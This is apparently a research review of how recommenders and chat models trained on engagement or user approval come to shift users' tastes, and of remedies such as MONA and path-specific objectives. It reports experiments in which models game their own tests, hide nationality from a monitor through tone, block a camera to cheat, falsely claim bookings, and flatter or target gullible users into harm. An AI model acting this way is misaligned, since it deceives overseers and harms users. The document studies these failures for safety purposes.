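The attempted remedy, context swapping, keeps a learner from collecting the delayed reward for its own actions. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and each moves to the next copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, the bonus goes to the learner that takes its place, so the cooperator no longer outscores that rival when the outer loop compares them. There must be more learners than steps between comparisons, or a learner could return to a copy in time to collect its own bonus.

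In the game, swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news service, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and it hampered learning when there was no outer loop. This is probably because the copies come to have different readers, and a recommender that suits a copy with mostly sports readers is wrong for one with mostly politics readers. Swapping also removes only the advantage of one learner over another. If all the learners push readers the same way, each receives readers whom the others have already changed.

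A company also runs an outer loop when it tests several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users. It could swap users between versions every day, but then it would struggle to tell which version brought them back.

### Penalising a predicted change in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) let the system optimize over a long horizon but penalize it for the changes it causes in users' preferences. Their method requires predicting those changes before deployment.

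They represent a user's tastes at time *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ, and an item as another list *x*ₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the engagement *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ. Nobody can observe *u*ₜ directly, so the method works from records of what past users saw and chose:

1. Train a network to estimate each user's next tastes from their history. An assumed rule converts tastes into choices, and training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.
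2. Simulate the new recommender. It offers some items, the model predicts a choice, the choice joins the history, and the cycle repeats.
3. Compare the resulting tastes with a trusted range, which the researchers call "safe shifts". They use two reference points, the user's starting tastes and the tastes the user would have developed on a random feed.
4. Train the recommender on the sum of three scores for the items that users choose, namely the engagement under their actual tastes, under their starting tastes and under their random-feed tastes.

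In the two-item example, suppose the user's tastes would have stayed the same on a random feed. Item A scores 1.0 under all three sets of tastes, for a total of 3.0. Item B scores 1.2 under the altered tastes, but only 0.8 (0.4 per visit) under both the original and the random-feed tastes. Its total is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.8, so the two-visit system now picks A.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. The users became more predictable, and so more profitable, if they acquired certain tastes. The table gives average totals over ten-step runs for recommenders trained directly on these users.

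| Recommender | Engagement | Score under starting tastes | Score under random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system made users' tastes converge and showed them items that their earlier selves would have slightly disliked. The short-horizon system moved tastes the same way, though less far, so a short horizon did not solve the problem here either. With the penalty, tastes stayed much closer to both reference points. Engagement was 30% lower with the penalty (5.28 against 7.49), which a company would notice, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. The high sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised systems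 were trained on that sum.

A company could not train on users' true tastes, so the researchers repeated the experiment with their learned model of users. The penalised long-horizon system again did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. An auditor using the learned model would have picked the better system, but would have estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value.

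### Choosing the trusted range

The hardest part is deciding which changes to trust. Users' starting tastes are a poor standard because people's tastes ought to be able to change. A system that meets this standard might keep a teenager on the same cartoons for years. Krueger and colleagues had already distinguished hiding an incentive to change people from rewarding a system for keeping them as they are. They often preferred hiding the incentive, since people also change their minds after hearing good arguments. The "starting" tastes may also have been shaped by an earlier recommender, if the records begin after it had been running for years.

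The random feed is meant to show how tastes would develop without a recommender. Ideally, the data would come from users who could look through everything available and choose freely, but no such users exist. A random feed still reflects whatever people upload, so if most uploads are celebrity clips, it too will push users toward them. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of trusted changes will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. Expanding the list to allow the jazz would also let more manipulation through. Other researchers avoid choosing a list by designing objectives that don't reward the recommender for effects it produces by changing the user's state.

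### Whether engagement matches what people say they want

All of this evidence comes from simulations. On real platforms, the nearest thing to a test of the reward is to compare what engagement ranking selects with what users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, mixed them, and asked the user about each one.

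The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the other political side. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall (0.06 standard deviations) but liked the political ones less (−0.18). Ranking by stated preference instead would have reduced the anger, but it would have left hostility toward the other side about the same and hidden many of that side's tweets. This result comes from re-sorting about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might do better.

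Smaller comparisons also suggest that engagement is a weak guide to what people say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that young adults put together themselves were even less similar to the engagement-maximising feed than random feeds were. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time and the ordinary feed 29% of the time, and were neutral the rest of the time. This is a modest improvement, and there was no clear preference when people filled in a structured form instead of being interviewed. None of these studies followed people's tastes over time.

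### Randomised changes to real feeds

Experiments that change the ranking can show whether it affects people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down on X, formerly Twitter. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to test five replacement rankings at once on Facebook, Reddit and X. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform to replace personalised feeds with random posts.

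| Experiment | People and length | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 people, one week of altered ranking | Warmth toward the other party up 2.1 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts, down 2.5 with more; no significant change in engagement |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people, six months | Gap in warmth between own and other party down 1.5 points out of 100; slightly worse user experience |
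| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 people, seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction; switching it off had no effect |
| Kalra | 2 million people with random feeds and 6 million controls, one month | Views of toxic posts down 27%, time on the platform down 35%; no detectable change in political attitudes |

Together, these results are good evidence that ranking can change attitudes by a small amount. The effects in Piccardi's experiment were barely statistically significant, but they reversed when the researchers moved posts in the opposite direction, and Stray's larger experiment found a similar reduction in hostility. For comparison, the gap between how warmly Americans feel toward their own party and toward the other has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Both experiments altered feeds only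 on computers, and people mostly scroll on phones, so a platform that changed its ranking for everyone might have a larger effect.

In both cases, though, researchers chose the direction of the change, and the platform's reward did not influence it. Stray's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that deployed feeds are very good at maximising use. The replacement rankings cut time on Facebook and Reddit by a fraction of a minute a day but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. If outsiders with a browser extension could increase use of X while making people slightly less hostile, X's own ranking was not maximising use.

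Gauthier's experiment is more relevant because it tested a platform's own algorithm. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, and kept following them. This may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since the followed accounts still appear in a chronological feed. The comparison is imperfect because people had chosen their original feed themselves, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. If this explanation is right, choosing a trusted range is also harder, because a chronological feed may already reflect years of algorithmic recommendations.

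Even here, nothing indicates that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because users who became more conservative would click more later. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so a system that ranks popular posts higher could produce the same result. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

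### Discovering a taste or creating one

Kalra concludes that tastes are largely fixed. People on random feeds saw fewer toxic posts but were 18% more likely to share the ones they saw, and those with the greatest appetite for such posts used the platform less and spent more time on other platforms. A month of random posts is a good way to test whether tastes fade when personalisation stops, but a poor test of whether personalisation created them, because a lasting change would look exactly like a fixed taste. The 35% drop in use also suggests a practical limit to using a random feed as a baseline, since many people will not stay on it long enough to develop "natural" tastes.

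A campaign to get people to sleep is the closest case to a live system learning from behaviour that its own feed induced. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., showed a randomly chosen group of users more clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended, because the recommender had learned from people's responses and showed them more celebrity content.

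Luo and colleagues believe that these viewers had wanted celebrity videos all along. They think the recommender had underestimated this interest and rarely showed such videos, so it lacked the data to correct the error until the campaign supplied it. Alternatively, the clips may have created some of the interest, which the recommender then reinforced. One could test this by offering celebrity videos to viewers who had not seen the campaign, since they would show interest straight away only if the taste already existed. On either account, staff at the platform chose to boost the clips to reduce use, and the recommender then exploited a change in behaviour that it had not aimed to cause.

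None of these field experiments shows a deployed system learning to change people's tastes to increase its reward. The incentive may well exist, since Carroll and colleagues cite work on long-horizon training led by YouTube and Meta, among others. To test whether such training leads a system to change tastes, a platform could train two recommenders on the same data, one rewarded for the current session and the other for a month of use, and randomly assign users to them. Afterwards it would offer both groups the same unpersonalised menu. If the long-horizon group had shifted toward tastes that bring in more clicks, the platform could retrain that system without rewarding it for later visits and see whether the shift stopped. Outside researchers could rarely run such a test, because they can usually change only what appears in a browser.

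## Training objectives that do not reward changing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes the need to list trusted changes in taste by calculating the reward differently. The system may still affect what a user likes, but it gets no reward for doing so.

### Delicate state and the routes to reward

The method divides everything the system can affect into delicate state and robust state. Delicate state is anything for which it is hard to specify what we want and which is easy to push deliberately in a harmful direction. A person's political views are an example, since few people would trust a company to specify which views its users should hold. Robust state is everything else, such as the bandwidth a video uses, which a company can price.

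A goal may be hard to specify for several reasons. There may be no acceptable way to rank political views. In other cases, the designers have a ranking in mind but cannot turn it into a formula. The law can also be an obstacle. A trading firm may know exactly which share price it wants, but training its software to bring about that price could be market manipulation.

The researchers draw a causal influence diagram to find out whether a system has an incentive to change delicate state. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what causes what. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use such diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to observe or control. When there is a single decision, the system can have an incentive to control something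 only if the arrows lead from the decision, through that thing, to a reward.

In the example of the gardening video and the celebrity clip, there are two routes:

- item shown → clicks today
- item shown → user's taste → clicks on the next visit

The user's taste lies on the second route, so a system whose reward counts both visits has an incentive to control that taste. Videos do affect tastes, and a designer cannot prevent this, but the designer can calculate the reward as if the first arrow on that route were missing.

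The diagram has to show real causes, and data alone may not reveal them. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which states the rule about control, includes pairs of diagrams that fit the same data, but only one diagram in each pair shows the incentive correctly.

### Scoring the system as if the user had not changed

A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action along some routes and ignores the others. In simplified notation, the score of an action *a* is

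score(*a*) = E[ Σₜ *r*(*S*ₜ(*a*), *Z̄*ₜ) ]

Here *S*ₜ(*a*) is the robust state at time *t* if the system takes action *a*, *r* is the reward, and E is the expected value. *Z̄*ₜ is a baseline, the delicate state that would have resulted if the system had taken some default action. Since *Z̄*ₜ is the same for every action, the system cannot raise its score by changing the delicate state.

If the baseline in the two-item example is a user whose tastes don't change, the best item on the next visit earns 0.5.

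| Item shown today | This visit | Next visit, ordinary reward | Total | Next visit, baseline user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gardening) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B (celebrities) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The next visit now adds 0.5 to both items' totals, so the totals differ only by today's clicks. The system picks A no matter how much weight it gives to the future.

A system trained this way can still respond to the user's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An agent with the ordinary reward pushes the person in and gets 10. If the designer calculates the reward as though the person will stay put, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes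 the long route. But if the person is already in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because it bases each new decision on the current situation.

A recommender with this objective would likewise show celebrity clips to someone who had become interested in them, whether through friends or through the recommender's own experiments. When the researchers made their agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then deliberately used the short route. They consider this adaptability desirable in many cases, but it means that a video service that constantly tries out random items can still benefit from tastes it created by chance.

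The most principled way to set the baseline is to simulate what would have happened under a system that the designer trusts, such as a random feed. A designer who cannot simulate this can use a rule for how tastes usually drift, or assume that tastes stay the same. The baseline must not depend on the system's own action, even indirectly, because the system could then be rewarded again for changing the user.

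Farquhar and colleagues tested all three baselines in the toy news service that Krueger's team had built. They treated readers' interests as delicate and readers' loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyal readers by serving them well. In 100 runs, each baseline slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy and lengthened training by less than 15%. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but had caused more of it by the end, as the recommenders that used it became more accurate.

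### Influence without an incentive

The readers' interests still drifted, and even a random recommender shifted those interests. In this simulation, any exposure to a topic raises a reader's interest in it, and an accurate recommender keeps showing readers the same topics. Even without a reward for changing people, a system can still change them as a side effect.

In the two-item example, if the celebrity clip earned 0.6 today instead of 0.4, its path-specific total would be 1.1, against 1.0 for the gardening video. The system would show the clip to get today's clicks, and the user's taste would shift just as much as before. Farquhar and colleagues mention a more worrying possibility, in which the content that best fits someone's current outlook also happens to radicalise them.

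The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning it is unlikely to be harmed unless something deliberately pushes it. The researchers compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since most people already face influences from many directions. The small effects in experiments on real feeds are consistent with this, but those experiments lasted months at most, and people on X kept following the accounts its algorithm had led them to. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single example can show.

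A company would also have to decide where to draw the line between taste and loyalty, estimate user beliefs that nobody can observe directly, and work out how those beliefs would have developed under the default action. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure this kind of effect, because the same user would have to have seen the video for one causal route and not have seen it for the other. The company therefore needs a simulator or strong assumptions.

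Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral choice. This is probably easier than listing trusted changes, because people who disagree about politics can still agree that a video service should not profit from changing anyone's politics. The simplest baseline, which holds tastes fixed, is easy enough for a company to try with the user models it already has.

### When the person's own standards can change

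Sometimes an AI system can change the standards by which a person would judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow, and it would be even less clear if the assistant had spent the time in between soothing her worries about her health because it had learned in training that this leads to higher satisfaction.

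Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward for each step. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, lets the reward change as well. It adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two parts of the definition differ from the usual one:

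- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* takes the world from state *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is how a person in cognitive state θ rates that step.

In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates seeing more at +100. The original Bob would want the system never to show them, even if he became a believer, and the believer would want it always to show them, so no behaviour is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous and add that the mathematics cannot resolve the ambiguity. With the same numbers but a different story, the same influence can seem welcome.

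They compare eight ways to define what the system should maximise.

| Objective | Standards that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | Favours converting Bob if the horizon is long enough |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Favours converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | Can lock people into their first views |
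| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Can still cause harmful influence, and gives up on improving those standards |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for the current step only | Favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
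| ParetoUD | Every set that the person could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders trained over long horizons come closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Converting Bob loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it produces a net gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of standards and a permanent switch between them. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the switch than the system could achieve without it, a long enough horizon always favours causing the switch.

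Shortening the horizon removes this kind of influence but can encourage another kind, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later. Training discourages clickbait only if it counts later visits, which was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

The final-reward objective resembles the usual way of training chat models on human ratings, because annotators rate an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or hides its flaws can therefore influence the rating that sets its reward.

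Judging the system by the person's initial standards fails in two ways, though it looks like a natural remedy. First, if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep him that way and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Retraining may not help, since Bob would ask for more of the same. Second, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, so by his initial standards the assistant should urge him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10, but the assistant keeps urging him because the original Derek would have approved.

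Carroll and colleagues classify the path-specific objective under natural shifts, and Derek's case is a problem for it too. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition, so an assistant judged against that baseline is still rewarded for pushing him toward poetry. It earns nothing for changing his standards, but they change anyway because of the life he now leads. Farquhar's team would count this as a side effect. Carroll's team uses a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every best behaviour changes the person's standards compared with inaction. The two definitions serve different purposes, so a developer who reports "no incentive to influence" should say which one they mean.

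ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight. It accepts a behaviour only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of standards the person could come to hold. Among the behaviours that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved by one set of standards without becoming worse by another. A maths tutor might pass if both the keen pupil and the reluctant one would prefer to have it. In Bob's case only inaction passes, and the researchers suggest that such a result may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

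These examples prove that each objective can fail but do not show how often it would. The researchers chose the numbers and assumed that they knew the person's standards and how these would change. The comparison with inaction is also hard to apply to a chat assistant, for which "inaction" could mean a refusal, a list of search results or no assistant at all.

The eight objectives also leave out what a person thinks about the change itself. Someone who installs a running app and asks it to push her cares how her preferences develop. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, and suggest that letting people rate the changes could help determine whether influence is legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on their work and holds that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. If so, the right objective depends on the product.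 Near-inaction is a sensible standard for a news feed's effect on its readers' politics, but it would make a language tutor useless.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a related method that needs no model of the user's mind. It combines myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method is designed to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that take several steps to set up. A system that changes a user today to collect more clicks tomorrow follows the same multi-step pattern.

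In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later. With MONA, it favours the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a panel, another model or a prediction market, but must evaluate the action before its results are known. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits.

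In a causal influence diagram of ordinary training, arrows run from the current action through the next state to the next reward. MONA does not use later rewards to train the current action, so the system has no incentive to control anything beyond the current step. It still has an incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer.

The overseer therefore has to approve of the right things. In the example of the two bank assistants, the candid one earns 0.3 points in the first month and the one that undermines the customer's confidence earns 0.1. An overseer who reads the conversations and cares about the customer would presumably widen that gap. An overseer who approves of whatever will sell most in the next eleven months would add 3.3 points for candour and 5.5 for undermining, which restores the totals from ordinary training, 3.6 and 5.6. The researchers prove more generally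 that if the overseer has perfect foresight about the original reward, MONA's best behaviour is the same as that of ordinary training. They present this as good news about performance, but it also means that when the original reward favours manipulation, such an overseer's approval will favour it too.

### What MONA prevented in experiments

The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but nobody checked that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it wrote tests that used an already sorted list, then code that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model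 earned a lower measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

The second setting is closer to manipulation. The model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly without alerting the monitor because it conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, it wrote more neutral summaries and scored about 70%, the best possible score without using nationality.

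Ordinary training produced the hidden code even when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

A variation on the loan task shows why the overseer must not look at outcomes. The researchers gave each summary to a separate, fixed model, which made the decision, and they used the result as the approval score. The summarising model soon learned to slant its tone so that the other model's decisions followed nationality. A bank's assistant could steer a customer with one-sided descriptions in the same way if its reward depended on what the customer decided next.

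The third setting is a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reanalysed the team's released data and confirmed that the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none with MONA. In that comparison, the approval came from a perfect model of the intended behaviour.

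Heath also tried approval scores from simple classifiers that had to learn what good behaviour looks like, as a real overseer would have to. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million.

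### The cost in performance, and flattery in one step

MONA is designed not to maximise total reward, so it will usually earn less of it. Where the reward is accurate, this means worse performance. The MONA paper gives the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. However, if the approval comes from an expert's own estimates of future reward, MONA does at least as well as copying the expert. MONA therefore loses the most performance on tasks that need brilliant strategies nobody understands, and advising a customer seldom requires those.

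In January 2025 the team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because better monitoring could still catch most reward hacking. They made an exception for properties so important to a developer that even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

MONA does nothing about hacks that take only one step, which is a more important limit for chatbots. If a flattering reply wins approval immediately, the system will learn to flatter. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that one-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less dangerous. That is plausible for an agent that tampers with its own tests, but less reassuring for influence on people, because a user may receive thousands of flattering replies, each harmless by itself. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also warn that a plan that looks best to people at every step might still end badly.

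Research on language models supports this concern. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for people's well-being, argues that training on immediate preferences already reinforces agreement and validation, even when these work against the user's longer-term interests. Training over a longer horizon does not fix a reward with this fault. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a chat model on whole conversations with a simulated patient, each with up to four replies. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but performance on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health support, improved at first and then declined. The chat model had learned some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, such as asking several questions in one message. Penalising these tricks appeared to help in both kinds of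 training.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticises current training for ignoring how users' preferences deteriorate over time. It proposes a different remedy, which is to track signs such as the loss of skills and feed them back into training as rewards or constraints. Tracking them is a good idea because it could reveal the side effects that a path-specific objective leaves in place. Basing rewards on them is riskier because it would add an arrow from the user's mind to the system's reward, giving the system an incentive to control either the user's mind or whatever the developer measures in its place. A developer could avoid this by using the measurements only to audit finished models, but always releasing the version with the best audit score would create an outer loop and could bring the incentive back.

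## Chat models trained on simulated users' approval

Users who click thumbs-up judge a reply right after reading it, relying on any beliefs it has just given them. A flattering or false reply can therefore earn the click in a single step, and MONA does not prevent this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on this kind of feedback to see what the models would learn. They used simulated users because repeatedly testing each new version on real people would have been expensive and, with topics like addiction and skipped medication, hard to justify.

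### How a language model plays the user

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. The team put it into four kinds of conversation, which they call environments:

- **Therapy-talk.** A person describes a problem such as gambling, smoking or violence.
- **Booking-assistance.** A person wants a ticket or a table. The booking tool returns an error, which only the chatbot can see.
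- **Action-advice.** A person is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication. Another model predicts whether they go ahead, and they then report back.
- **Political-questions.** A person asks for an opinion in words that give away their own ideology.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough for the chatbot never to meet the same one twice in training.

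A second language model played the user. It was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except in action-advice, where the team used GPT-4o-mini because Llama was not realistic enough. The team gave the model a description of what the person wanted and asked how that person would rate the latest reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. In an invented example, a model that puts 50% on a rating of 8, 30% on 7 and 20% on 9 produces a score of 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9.

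Training repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot holds a new batch of conversations, and the user model scores them.
2. The software treats the best-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. From 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, makes replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up data because it does not need two answers to the same question.
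4. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

The team trained until the ratings levelled off, then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one.

To count harmful conversations, they had GPT-4o-mini score each transcript from 1 to 10 for harm or, with bookings, for lying and for talking the user out of the purchase. They rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted every conversation above 0.5. In action-advice, they counted how often the user took the harmful action.

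### Higher ratings for worse advice

Harmful behaviour increased greatly in all four environments, within just a few rounds of training. The users' ratings rose along with it.

| Environment | Average rating before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk, all users exploitable | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political-questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

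In one action-advice conversation, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a single dose of their anti-rejection drug. The trained chatbot tells them to trust their gut and suggests that one dose won't matter much. The patient skips it and reports feeling free, and the chatbot congratulates them. Simulated users felt good at first after making harmful choices, so persuading them to make one raised the ratings of the chatbot's later replies. In the booking-assistance conversations, the chatbot learned to say it had booked a table when the booking tool had failed.

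Some of this behaviour spread to conversations outside the training. The chatbot trained on action-advice lied consistently about bookings, which it had not been trained on, and its booking ratings rose from 2.91 to 7.68. Training on therapy talk raised political ratings from 6.76 to 9.56, almost as high as training on politics did. A company that collects thumbs-up clicks in one part of a product could therefore cause problems in another.

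The same harms appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model. Lengthening the horizon from one or two exchanges to as many as ten did not make the harms noticeably worse, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Their results are evidence that a short horizon is enough for serious harm, but they provide little evidence about what a longer one would add.

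### Two exploitable users in a hundred

Few people in a therapy-like conversation would reward a chatbot for encouraging a habit they want to quit. The team therefore split the therapy-talk users into an exploitable group, which they call "gameable", and everyone else. For the overspending conversations, for instance, the team wrote prompts describing exploitable users as wanting the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the others as wanting it to tell them not to.

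The chatbot received a short profile of each user but not these prompts. The profiles resembled the information that a commercial chatbot's memory feature stores. Those of exploitable users described them as gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, and the others described people who made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to tell them from the rest. In one example, two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife, send the same message asking for help with anger. The chatbot offers to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his stress, but it tells the suggestible Mateo that his staff and family are weak and that he should yell at them more.

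| Therapy-talk users | Rating before training | Trained on exploitable users only | Trained with 2% exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | 4.30 | 8.61 | 6.50 |
| Everyone else | 6.79 | 1.42 | 7.14 |

A company would quickly notice the chatbot in the middle column, because most of its users would hate it. Both exploitable and ordinary users rate the chatbot in the right column higher than the original. If 2% of users are exploitable, the average rating rises from 6.74 to 7.13, and nearly nine-tenths of that gain comes from ordinary users. To someone watching the average, this would look like a modest, healthy improvement.

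An earlier version of the paper, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), also said that the effect hardly weakened when less than 2% of users were exploitable. The conference version leaves this out. Even at 2%, a service with 100 million users would have two million exploitable users.

The word "gullible" is a rather obvious hint, so the team ran follow-ups without it. In one, the profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target those who liked red even faster. In others, the chatbot had no profile and had to identify exploitable users from the conversation. Where the groups were hardest to tell apart, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with everyone else.

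Half of the users in these follow-ups were exploitable, and that share strongly affects how much evidence the chatbot needs to single them out. Based on the table, full encouragement gains about 4.3 points with an exploitable user and loses about 5.4 with anyone else, so it produces a net gain only if the chance that the user is exploitable exceeds roughly 55%. When half of all users are exploitable, a faint hint is enough to pass that threshold, but when 2% are, the hint has to be about 60 times as common among exploitable users as among the rest. A clear label in a profile can be that distinctive, but a passing remark may not be. The experiments show a chatbot finding a small minority with clear labels and a large group with subtle cues, but not a small minority with subtle cues.

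A designer training on thumbs-up clicks could reduce targeting by keeping stored profiles out of the training conversations. This would not help with weaknesses that all users share, such as being unable to see that a booking has failed.

### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through three public tests, on which lower scores are better. The first measures how far a model's quiz answers shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem or an argument depends on whether the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third gives the model unfinished sentences and measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic.

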